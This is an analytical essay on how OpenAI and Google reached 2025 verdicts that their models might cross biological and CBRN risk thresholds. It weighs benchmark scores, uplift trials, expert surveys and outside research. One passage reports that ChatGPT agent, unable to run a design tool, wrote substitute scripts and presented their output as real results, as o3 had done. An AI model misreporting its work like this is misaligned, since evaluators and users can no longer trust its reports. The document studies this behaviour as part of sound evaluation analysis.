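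That makes the earlier verdicts harder to explain. If OpenAI's models were on the cusp in February, the chance that they had already crossed the threshold was presumably not tiny. OpenAI gave no probability and no cutoff, so readers cannot tell why the total was high enough in July but not in April. Before ChatGPT agent existed, Stein-Perlman had made a related objection in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, where he pointed out that OpenAI did not explain how it had concluded that its models were on the cusp, or what results would change that conclusion.

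### Four tests that hardly moved

OpenAI used the same four question sets for all three releases. The versions in the table differ in safety training and web access, so small differences in their results mean little.

| Test | Deep research, February | o3 and o4-mini, April | ChatGPT agent, July | Human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | Above 20% in every category | Above 20% in every category | Above 20% in every category | None given |
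| Virology troubleshooting | 62% | Above 40% | No higher than earlier models | Average 40% |
| ProtocolQA | 28% | 43% for o3, later lowered | Highest of the models shown, but below 42% | Median expert 42%, consensus 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 72% | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80% | 80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus 80% |

The long-answer questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience working with dangerous biological agents, and used an AI model to grade the answers. As early as February, OpenAI described this test as close to saturation.

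The virology test has 350 multiple-choice questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio supplied them, but the format and human baseline differ from those of its Virology Capabilities Test, so the human averages on the two tests are not comparable. Even GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, scored above 40%, so the test had stopped being useful for ruling out danger well before July. The top score in February was 62%, which left plenty of room for improvement, but OpenAI found none with ChatGPT agent, even in a helpful-only version with web access. This is fairly good evidence that the model's skill at virology troubleshooting had not jumped.

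For ProtocolQA, OpenAI used 108 questions, each about a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added. The model reads what went wrong and explains in its own words how to fix it. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience provided the human scores. ChatGPT agent scored higher than any other model shown, but below both the median expert and the experts' consensus.

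In April, OpenAI reported that a helpful-only o3 with web access scored just above the median expert, but still concluded that o3 was below High. By July, OpenAI had removed more contamination and placed every model, including o3, below the median, yet it treated ChatGPT agent as High. If this test had determined the verdicts, o3 should have been rated High and ChatGPT agent below High.

The tacit-knowledge questions test what people normally learn only by working in the field or trying a protocol themselves. No model beat the experts' consensus score of 80%, but every model shown in July beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Deep research had already scored 72% in February, when OpenAI rated it Medium, so neither human baseline distinguishes ChatGPT agent from it.

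OpenAI also looked for signs of its next level, Critical, which covers help with new kinds of biological threat. Experts from Signature Science, a national security contractor, rated none of the model's conversations Critical. They found that it could summarise published work effectively but gave no significant help with designing new threats that were both feasible and dangerous.

### What SecureBio saw

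The best evidence for something new came from eight members of SecureBio's AI group, who used a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. They judged it about as good as o3 on tasks that gain little from collecting and analysing many sources, and better on tasks that gain a lot. According to OpenAI, they thought this gave the model some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. Anthropic's unnamed testers had made a similar remark about Opus 4, but OpenAI named its testers and explained how the model differed from o3.

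The clearest number comes from World-Class Biology, a private benchmark of questions written by experienced biologists that only a small number of scientists could answer. SecureBio picked ten that depended mainly on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. Some required a fact from a single publication, and others required combining several specific papers. ChatGPT agent answered four of the ten correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

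Four out of ten is a very imprecise estimate of the model's success rate on questions like these, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 74%. If ChatGPT agent were no better than o3 and had a 15% chance of getting each question right, it would still get four or more right about 5% of the time.

The way SecureBio chose the questions could also make o3 look worse than it is. Some questions may have qualified because o3 happened to do badly on them. If the 1.5 average comes from the same runs SecureBio used to choose the questions, o3's true success rate is probably higher than 15%. At a 20% success rate, the chance of getting four or more right by luck rises to 12%.

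Even a sample this small can show that ChatGPT agent sometimes answers questions that o3 usually fails, which is what SecureBio set out to test. But SecureBio deliberately chose questions that suited the model's new strength, so the results can't be used to estimate how much better it was across the whole benchmark. They are even less informative about novices making weapons. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) calls it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

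SecureBio's other question sets did not show a general improvement. On 15 hard questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, ChatGPT agent failed, as o3 had. It did worse than o3 on selected questions from two private tests, one on dangerous human pathogens and one on molecular biology. But OpenAI reported that the product's behaviour apparently changed during those two tests, when the model stopped doing long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after about 15 seconds. Those scores are therefore weak evidence of its real ability, although they suggest that its advantage depended heavily on long research.

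ChatGPT agent had mixed results on tasks that required it to use tools. It almost always got a perfect score on a common DNA-design exercise. It partly succeeded at a simulated acquisition task and avoided an error that had often stopped earlier models. In a third task, it could not run a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as real results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same.

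Two SecureBio virologists also questioned the model for about ten hours. They found it better than earlier models at citing sources, including obscure publications, and at covering background, experimental design and practical advice in a single conversation. Most of these improvements concern finding and organising existing knowledge. That could still help novices a great deal, because they often don't know which papers to look for or how to put them together.

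A comparison with deep research would have shown how new these abilities were, but OpenAI reported no score for deep research on the ten World-Class Biology questions. Deep research had been doing long literature searches since February, so some of the gain over o3 may already have been available in a product rated Medium.

### What the experts thought about novices

OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the agent. They tried potentially dangerous biological tasks and estimated how much the model would help different kinds of user. Their average rating for its success was about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. They found its answers to knowledge questions close to those of a subject specialist. It did less well on tasks that required it to act, such as working with biological design tools, because of incomplete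 responses and technical glitches.

OpenAI gave no rating for an earlier model on the same scale, so we can't tell from the 7.7 whether ratings jumped or rose steadily. The 7.7 measures how well experts completed tasks with the model. Experts know what to ask and can often spot a wrong answer, while a novice may not.

The experts saw the greatest benefit for graduate students and researchers moving in from other fields, who already had laboratory experience and judgement. They had more doubts about inexperienced users, such as undergraduates with some biology, who would still need practical skills and critical judgement. OpenAI's definition of a novice plausibly includes those undergraduates, so the experts were less confident about the people the threshold was meant for than about people above that level.

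They did not dismiss the danger from novices, however. They thought the real threat arises "when a resourceful novice is willing to persist". The model still made mistakes that could set back even someone with partial experience by months and cost thousands of dollars. Such mistakes might make a casual user give up, while a determined group with money might treat them as a delay.

OpenAI's analysis of possible attackers covered novices, as well as experts who might use the model to create, modify and deploy known threats. These experts fall outside the definition of High, but OpenAI protected against them before launch. Part of the case for safeguards therefore did not depend on whether the model had crossed the novice threshold.

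### A controlled trial with the safeguards on

OpenAI did run a controlled comparison with novices, but to test its safeguards. The participants were contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering fields other than biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes on producing biological agents, one with ordinary resources such as search engines and one with ChatGPT agent. One topic was the toxin abrin and the other was anthrax. OpenAI reported these average scores, with 95% confidence intervals:

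| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

With ChatGPT agent, the average score was 5.8 points higher on the abrin quiz and 0.9 points lower on the anthrax quiz. If the groups are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 15 points on abrin and from −13 to 11 on anthrax. Both intervals include zero, so neither quiz shows a clear effect.

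OpenAI had designed the trial to detect only a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations. It tested whether the effect was larger than that and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Testing instead whether the effect was smaller than 0.6 would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. The data therefore count against a large effect but do not rule out a small or moderate one.

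When OpenAI later argued that its safeguards were sufficient, it made the stronger claim that "novices were unable to gain significant uplift". This is true only in the sense that the trial found no statistically significant effect. The trial was also short. OpenAI's own analysis assumes that an attacker would need to question the model for weeks or months, and a one-hour quiz provides little evidence about how much the model would help over that time.

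The result does not contradict the High verdict, because participants used a version of the product that would refuse dangerous requests, and the threshold concerns what the model could do without safeguards. Anthropic's planning trial was much smaller, but it tested a model without safeguards. OpenAI published no comparable trial, so its estimate of how much the model would help novices rested on question sets and expert opinion. In June, OpenAI had said it was investing in laboratory studies in which novices perform harmless substitute tasks, but it cited no results from them in July.

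### Why July and not April

The wording of OpenAI's rule did not change between the two verdicts. OpenAI first applied the second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April, to o3 and o4-mini on 16 April. Three months later, it reached a different verdict on ChatGPT agent, which had similar scores on most tests.

Neither simple rule explains both decisions. If OpenAI had to show that a model was safe, o3 should have failed, because OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of the High threshold and its test results as lower bounds. If it had to show that a model was dangerous, ChatGPT agent should have been released without the High classification, because OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence.

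A fixed cutoff somewhere in between could explain them. For instance, OpenAI might act once it sees a 40% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and might have put o3 at 35% and ChatGPT agent at 45%. The improvement in literature research would then be enough to change the verdict. This is the most favourable reading of the cumulative argument, but it would mean that o3 only narrowly avoided High and that OpenAI was much less sure about o3 than the phrase "do not reach the High threshold" suggests.

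It seems more likely that OpenAI changed how it applied its rule. The framework defines High by what a model "can" do for novices. OpenAI's Keren Gu, in a launch statement reproduced in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, described High as covering a model that "could significantly lower barriers to bio misuse", "even if risk isn't certain". Gu's description makes it much easier to classify a model as High when the evidence is unclear, and o3 might well have met that standard in April.

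The state of OpenAI's safeguards may help explain the timing. Its policy does not allow it to release a model it rates High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, so the same verdict on o3 could have delayed its launch. By July, the company had spent three months running and improving the protections on o3. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI waited for these protections to be ready before reading the evidence more cautiously, and its work on safeguards may simply have kept pace with what it expected of the models.

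OpenAI had weaker evidence of a jump in capability than Anthropic did, and gave less sign of applying the same standard throughout. ChatGPT agent's gain in literature research was probably real, but OpenAI measured it on ten selected questions, without comparing the agent with deep research. OpenAI kept the precautionary reading when it later released GPT-5, again choosing the High classification and repeating almost word for word its sentence about lacking definitive evidence.

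## Google and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025

Google's verdict changed in 45 days, about half the three months between OpenAI's verdicts on o3 and ChatGPT agent. On 17 June 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable general model, had not reached the danger line for CBRN weapons. On 1 August it released Deep Think, a model from the same family, and could not rule out that this one had. Google used the same definition of the danger line both times, which would make this the easiest of the three verdicts to explain if the company had not also added a new kind of test.

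### Two lines, two findings

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has the company regularly run "early warning evaluations" on its best models. Each has an alert threshold, meant to show when a model may reach the CCL before the next round of tests. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, describes these thresholds as "significantly below the actual CCLs". When a model crosses one, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL, with outside experts if necessary, and draws up a response plan.

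A model can therefore reach the alert threshold while still well short of the CCL, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in cybersecurity. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards, but it concluded that the model had not reached the CCL. It later concluded the same about Deep Think.

In the CBRN domain, Google DeepMind found that Deep Think had "enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach the alert threshold. This time it did not decide whether the model had reached the CCL. The entry in the results table is "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached", and Google called for further study in the accompanying text. Its statement that it "cannot rule out" the CCL appears only later, in the section on mitigations, as the reason for launching the model with extra safeguards.

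That phrase could mean that Google had weighed the evidence and found a serious chance that the model was dangerous, but it could equally mean that Google had not finished its work. A company that has barely begun testing a model can rule out very little, even if the model is harmless. Anthropic at least published a trial result and the threshold it nearly reached. Google did not estimate how close Deep Think was to the CCL or say what result would have settled the question. In a later analysis, Google found that Deep Think had not reached the CCL, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

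Google also did not say which weapons it was worried about. The CCL covers all four CBRN fields, and the company withheld its threat models to prevent misuse. Biology is the most likely concern, because it was the only field covered by both the multiple-choice and the open-ended tests, and the framework's one example of a route to mass casualties is "a self-replicating CBRN agent". Still, Google's verdict is less clearly about biology than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

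Some press coverage confused the alert threshold with the CCL. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the model "may have reached" the alert threshold, although Google had said outright that it had. The article then explained this as an ability to "significantly aid low-resourced actors", which is close to the definition of the CCL, and Google had not said whether the model had reached that level.

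In practice, Google treated Deep Think much as if it had reached the CCL. Its framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low, before general release of any model at that level. Google wrote one for Deep Think, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it before launch. The precaution probably did not burden Google much. Its protection against model theft already met the standard for this CCL, and only AI Ultra subscribers could use Deep Think, with a daily limit on requests. Outsiders cannot judge the safety case. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* criticizes Google for publishing almost no information about the safeguards it relied on.

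### What the routine tests showed

Google used three outside sets of multiple-choice questions: an earlier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, three parts of LAB-Bench, and the biology and chemistry parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of general hazardous knowledge. It shuffled the answer options over 100 runs and averaged the scores so that chance and option order would not distort them. Deep Think beat the best previous Gemini model on every set, which Google DeepMind described as "a general trend of increasing scores".

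Google had used the same words about Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. It had also called that model's scores "statistically higher" than the next best model's. It did not repeat that claim for Deep Think, so some of the newer gains may be due to chance.

These question sets were rule-out tests, so they could not have shown that Deep Think was dangerous. They could no longer offer much reassurance either, because Epoch AI considered two of the three largely saturated and Google gave no score at which any of them would trigger the alert. By Epoch AI's count in June, benchmarks of this kind made up about 80% of Google's biological risk evaluations, compared with about 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. Google therefore had less other evidence to rely on as these benchmarks saturated.

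The open-ended questions allow a closer comparison because Google gave Deep Think the same prompts as earlier models. Each concerned one step of a longer process, and the difficulty ranged from what a layperson might ask to what only an experienced specialist could answer. Experts judged the answers for accuracy, completeness and practical usefulness. They found Deep Think's answers often more detailed, and sometimes more accurate or more realistic in practice, than earlier models' answers. The model still did not consistently help with all the "key bottleneck steps", the difficult stages on which an attack depends. Google described these results but published no grades.

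Independent groups tested the model with their own methods, and Google had only their interim results when it launched the model. The groups found better planning and "specific and sometimes actionable technical capability". They also found inconsistencies and errors that only an expert would notice, and these are a serious obstacle for a novice. Google summarised the findings as some increase in capability, with some limitations similar to those of previous models.

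Deep Think's clearest gains were in other subjects. It scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6%. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, Deep Think scored 60.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%. Google said it ran its full set of danger tests because of "exceptional differences" from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models, but it didn't specify what they were.

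Such gains do not necessarily extend to every field. Deep Think performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro on machine learning research tasks, and outside testers found its cyber abilities similar to those of earlier models. Google considered the model exceptional overall but reported steady progress in CBRN, writing that it "continues the trend of increased model capabilities".

### The expert survey

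Google based its finding that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold mainly on a different exercise, together with the model's general capabilities. Eight internal and seven external experts did focused red-teaming, working through specific attack scenarios and considering everything a low-resourced attacker would need. Google then surveyed them on how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time the attacker would save. Google DeepMind reported that the experts saw "substantial uplift in some parts of the harm journey" compared with web searches. Google did not explain separately why it left the CCL open.

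Google published none of the estimates and did not say how much the experts agreed. It also described no blinding or comparison model. The experts presumably knew they were examining a new and unusually capable system. If they had worked through the same scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro, without knowing which model they were using, they might have found substantial uplift there too.

The choice of scenarios probably also affected the result. Google selected them using early signs from its recurring tests and the model's performance, so the experts may have spent most of their time where Deep Think looked strongest. Like the results from the questions SecureBio picked for ChatGPT agent, these results cannot show how much the model helps on average.

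Google acknowledged that the experts disagreed about the baseline, meaning an attacker's chance of success without the model. Such disagreement can produce very different estimates of uplift, even among experts who agree on the chance of success with the model. If two experts both put that chance at 8%, but one puts the baseline at 2% and the other at 5%, the first will report an uplift of 4× and the second an uplift of 1.6×.

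It is also hard to get from uplift in "some parts" of an attack to uplift overall. If an attack has *n* stages, and *p* is the chance of completing each stage once the earlier ones have succeeded, the overall chance of success is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If a process has three stages with chances of success of 50%, 40% and 1%, the overall chance is 0.2%. A model that raises the 40% to 80% doubles the overall chance to 0.4%, while one that raises the 1% to 10% increases it tenfold to 2%. In either case, an expert could truthfully report substantial uplift in part of the process. This is why Google's other assessment focused on bottlenecks, and why its survey result is hard to interpret without knowing which stages the experts had in mind. Google's definition of the CCL does not settle whether an increase from 0.2% to 0.4% would count as a "substantial increase".

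Agreeing on a baseline in advance would have only partly helped. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), eleven cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware with the help of models of different strengths. The researchers fixed the chance without a model at 25%. The results still had wide confidence intervals, largely because two groups of experts disagreed in their estimates.

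*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) used a more careful design, with 46 technical experts, 12 of them in biology, and 32 specialists in the operations of terrorists and other armed or criminal groups. An adjudicator stepped in when raters differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30% on a likelihood. Google described no comparable procedure for resolving disagreements. By November, it was at least giving its red-teamers a common baseline, in the form of a short summary of what the internet alone offers at each stage.

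Even a well-run survey would leave a lot of uncertainty. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that researchers cannot check such estimates against outcomes, because biological attacks have been few and very different from one another. More experts and better procedures can make the estimates more consistent without showing that they are right.

The survey was still useful for the decision Google had to make in August. Specialists had looked for help beyond what web search offers and had found some. That would give a developer that must show its model is safe good reason not to clear it. But the survey cannot show whether the help was new.

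### Comparing Deep Think with Gemini 2.5 Pro

| Evidence on CBRN | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June | Deep Think, August |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Statistically higher than the previous best on every set | Higher than the previous best on every set |
| Open-ended questions | Often detailed and accurate, but no consistent help with all bottlenecks | Often more detailed, sometimes more accurate, but no consistent help with all bottlenecks |
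| Outside testers | Detailed in some scenarios, but too general to enable an attacker | Some gains and some familiar limits (interim) |
| Scenario red-teaming and survey by 15 experts | None reported | Substantial uplift in some parts |
| Alert threshold | Not reached | Reached |
| CCL | Not reached | Left open |

In June, Google cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly because the model had difficulty with bottlenecks. It did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", Google wrote, "and therefore does not cross the CCL". In August, Google reported the same limitation for Deep Think in almost the same words but no longer drew that conclusion. Deep Think may have come closer to overcoming the bottlenecks, but the published descriptions do not show how much closer.

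The June findings were also less reassuring than the verdict implied. Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro might make several stages of some attacks easier for actors with few resources. In August, it wrote that Deep Think provided "uplift in some stages of some harm journeys", and this time found that the model had reached the alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro might also have reached the threshold if Google had judged it by the August description.

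Google had also played down the June results by noting that users could already get many of the same outputs from Gemini 2.0. That comparison is barely relevant to the CCL, which uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. If Gemini 2.0 already gave an attacker useful help, that help should have counted towards the threshold. OpenAI avoided this mistake by adding up small gains against a fixed starting point. Google also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with open-source search, which is closer to the right baseline, and found "incremental uplift".

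The short interval between the verdicts raises another puzzle. In June, Google said that models developed before its next regular round of testing were unlikely to reach the CBRN threshold. Let *A* be the alert threshold and *L* the CCL. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the measured capabilities of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think, and *u* is the uncertainty about Deep Think, the two verdicts imply

*c*₁ < *A* and *c*₂ + *u* ≥ *L*

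and therefore

(*c*₂ − *c*₁) + *u* > *L* − *A*

The gain from one model to the next, plus the uncertainty, must have been larger than the buffer between the alert threshold and the CCL. Google had designed that buffer to last until its next regular tests, though it also tests early when it sees exceptional progress. Deep Think may have been a very large step, Google may have been very unsure about it, or the buffer may have been smaller than Google intended. The routine CBRN results give little support for a very large step, so the uncertainty or the size of the buffer probably accounts for much of the change.

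Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have been more capable than the June tests showed. The expert red-teaming could have tested this, but Google appears not to have run it on that model. In June, Google listed only two types of internal CBRN test, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. In August, it listed the same two and wrote that for Deep Think it had "additionally carried out in-depth expert red-teaming".

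The nearest equivalent for Gemini 2.5 Pro was an outside group's exercise on a preview version from May. Experts in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers and used the model to write a plan within set limits on time and resources. The group graded each plan for scientific and logistical feasibility. It found the model's steps "too broad and high level to enable a malicious actor". This is evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was limited. But Google did not report that the group estimated an attacker's chance of success, so the result cannot be compared with the August survey.

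Google handled a similar problem better in cybersecurity. After the June report, it made a few of its hacking challenges more realistic, which also made them harder and lowered older models' scores. Google DeepMind disclosed the change and compared Deep Think with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the revised set, so readers could see that the newer model was better even though the test had changed. In the CBRN domain, Google introduced the new model and the new method together, and nobody outside the company can separate their effects.

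### A more sensitive method

Google gave its evaluation method some of the credit, writing that its "evolving evaluations process" with internal and external experts had "enhanced our ability to identify areas of significant uplift" and the remaining gaps in the model's information.

A better test can make a model easier to clear by reducing random error, but it can also correct a systematic underestimate by finding help that cruder tests missed, which raises the measured capability of every model. Google's remark and its move from a clear "no" in June to an open question in August fit a corrected underestimate better. If the expert exercise revealed uplift that the routine tests had missed, Gemini 2.5 Pro probably provided some of that uplift too.

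Google could have applied the same rule throughout and reached a different verdict because it had looked harder, without becoming more nervous or lowering its standard. The wording of the CCL supports this reading, since Google did not revise it until September, when Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its CCL definitions. The alert threshold, however, could have moved between June and August without any change to the written policy. Google tied the alert for machine learning research to a specific average score, but in the CBRN domain it disclosed no such figure and relied largely on expert judgement.

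Google chose the scenarios partly because of early signs from its recurring tests, so the closer look may itself have been a response to something new. Those tests may have found something more worrying than the published summaries show. But Google did not say that the experts' findings had changed its view of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in November it still named Deep Think as the first model to reach the CBRN alert threshold.

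## Outside evidence available by mid-2025

With Google's decision, three companies had reached similar verdicts within ten weeks, on different models and under different policies. This may be because all three had seen the same outside research. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-commissioned review, warned that rapid progress on tests of dangerous knowledge made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". Anthropic and Google described their own models in similar terms a few months later.

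### The Virology Capabilities Test

All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Jasper Götting and colleagues at SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC published it in April 2025, a month before Anthropic's verdict. Each question describes a practical problem in a virology laboratory and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Götting's team wanted to test the kind of advice that researchers usually get from colleagues because textbooks leave it out.

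SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team built its virology test. The team recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate research and an average of nearly six. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions based on their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with neither side knowing who the other was. The team then dropped every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The test omits general molecular and cell biology and a small part of virology that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

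The virologists in the human baseline averaged 22.1%, even though they had internet access and answered only questions in areas they had named as their own strengths. The format partly explains this low score. In the version SecureBio recommends, each question lists several statements, and the person must select all the correct ones and no others. A question with five statements would have 31 possible selections, so a blind guess would succeed about 3% of the time.

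Another reason, according to SecureBio, is that each answer represents the agreement of a few virologists, and individual experts were worse than expected at identifying it. Models have learned from text by many specialists, which may help them predict what a group of experts would conclude. Outscoring experts on this test therefore doesn't establish that a model is a better virologist.

| Model | VCT score | Percentile among experts |
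|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | 26.9% | Not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% | 75th |
| o1 | 35% | Not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94th |

The percentiles compare each model with individual experts on the questions those experts answered.

The test covers standard methods that laboratories use every day for beneficial work, so it does not measure how hazardous a model is. It also gives the model a clear description of the problem, which a novice might not manage to provide. SecureBio replied that tutorials and the models themselves could teach a beginner enough to ask such questions. Nobody tried the models' answers in a laboratory, so the scores could not show whether the advice would fix a failed experiment. Almost all the participants SecureBio asked expected that such a model would make them much more productive,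 but none of them used one in their work.

Models had also outscored experts long before the verdicts. According to SecureBio, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first to beat the median virologist. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above the expert average almost a year before Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4.

Developers knew of these scores before April 2025. Chow reported in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that the test's creators had sent the results to the major companies months earlier. xAI acknowledged the work in February, the same month Anthropic left Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2. OpenAI then placed o3 below High in April, and in June Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold. Developers had therefore cleared the two highest-scoring models in the table, so a high VCT score did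 not by itself lead to a precautionary verdict.

It may have had more influence on safeguards. OpenAI told Chow it had deployed new protections against biological risks with o3 and o4-mini, and xAI had said it might use safeguards for virology questions. Anthropic had published its models' scores without proposing specific measures. Google declined to comment.

### A steady rise in scores

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) helps in judging whether capability had suddenly jumped, because it compares 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. Justen ran each model ten times on eight sets of biology questions. The best score on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 did twice as well as expert virologists. Several models also matched or beat experts on other tests,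 including the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy and the LAB-Bench questions on DNA cloning.

A fourfold rise over 29 months is two doublings, or one about every 14 or 15 months. Progress could still have jumped at some point in that period, but there is no sign of a jump in the VCT scores above. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 6.7 points in the four months between its two versions, and o3 scored 10.2 points higher than the second version about six months later. Both gains work out at roughly 1.7 points a month, so the pace was much the same in the months just before the verdicts, though the match may be partly luck because these are only three models from two companies.

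Justen also found that scores on some older tests had levelled off well below 100%, which he attributed to saturation and errors in the questions. A test with many faulty answers can therefore stop distinguishing between models long before they get perfect scores. One of these tests was the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Google used for Deep Think.

The VCT held up better, and scores on it have kept rising. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's latest model scored about 61% on both the original test and a newer version that is harder to pass with shortcuts.

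### What forecasters expected

Progress on the VCT surprised many specialists. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the VCT.

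In the survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect a model to match a top team of virologists on a test until after 2030. The researchers then worked with SecureBio to obtain scores from teams of virologists, and found that o3 had already matched the best team in April 2025, at least five years earlier than forecast. According to the paper, models had probably also met another of the survey's milestones, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

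The experts were imagining a world in which a model reached this level by early 2026, years before most of them expected it. AI in such a world would probably be more capable in other ways too, and some of the added risk may have come from those abilities. Their estimates therefore don't show that o3 had made an epidemic five times as likely.

Even so, the estimates show why a small probability could justify safeguards. An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% in the annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths is equivalent to an expected loss of

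(0.015 − 0.003) × 100,000 = 1,200 lives a year

or more. The experts also thought that precautions would work. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, they put the annual risk at 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

The survey appeared in July, too late to influence Anthropic. Its respondents also had little evidence for translating test scores into real danger. Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked forecasters how much models would help novices in a laboratory (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Most overestimated the help, which suggests that people can underestimate models' progress on tests and still overestimate its practical effect.

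### The argument over hands-on skill

The scores are more worrying if people can learn to make a biological weapon from text. Many sceptics doubt that they can, because laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, argued that this assumption had led developers to underestimate the danger.

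The two researchers, writing for the research organisation RAND, cited people who had done complex technical work without formal expertise, including a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011. They also reviewed past efforts to document how scientists construct pathogens, and argued that written instructions can convey how to do such work. They then held dialogues with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that all three could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. The final version, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), concluded that models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons".

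All three models date from 2024. If Brent and McKelvey are right, the danger predates the verdicts, and only the companies' willingness to recognise it changed in 2025. But the dialogues show only what a model can explain, not whether a novice could carry out the instructions or would get any further than with a search engine. The explosives case is also weak support, because chemistry and virology require different practical skills, and one success does not show how many other people failed. The paper appeared on 12 June, three weeks after Anthropic's verdict.

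*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It reviewed four studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. The earliest, in which small groups of students questioned chatbots, suggested that the models could help, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. Trials by RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, included that comparison, and neither found a statistically significant effect. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but did not make clear whether the result was significant.

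Peppin and colleagues also objected to the reasoning that links information to harm. An attacker has to turn an idea into a biological agent, grow and test it, and release it successfully. Each stage needs materials, equipment or skills that a chatbot cannot supply. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people have the necessary skills and access to materials, and they knew of no study that had measured how better information changes the chance of completing the later stages. They therefore recommended studying the whole chain and paying more attention to specialised biological AI tools.

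This criticism of the threat models still applied in mid-2025, but the trial results were less relevant by then. The review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, first appeared as a preprint in December 2024 and covered models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3. Small trials can also miss a real effect, as the original researchers acknowledged. Several of the review's authors worked at Cohere or Mistral AI, which have a commercial interest in how much safety testing others expect of them.

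Much of the disagreement is about what needs to be proved. Brent and McKelvey treated accurate guidance as a serious danger in itself, while Peppin and colleagues wanted evidence that it would make a successful attack more likely. Nobody had produced that evidence by the summer of 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still found "substantial uncertainty" about the practical effect, citing material barriers to making weapons and the difficulty of running uplift studies.

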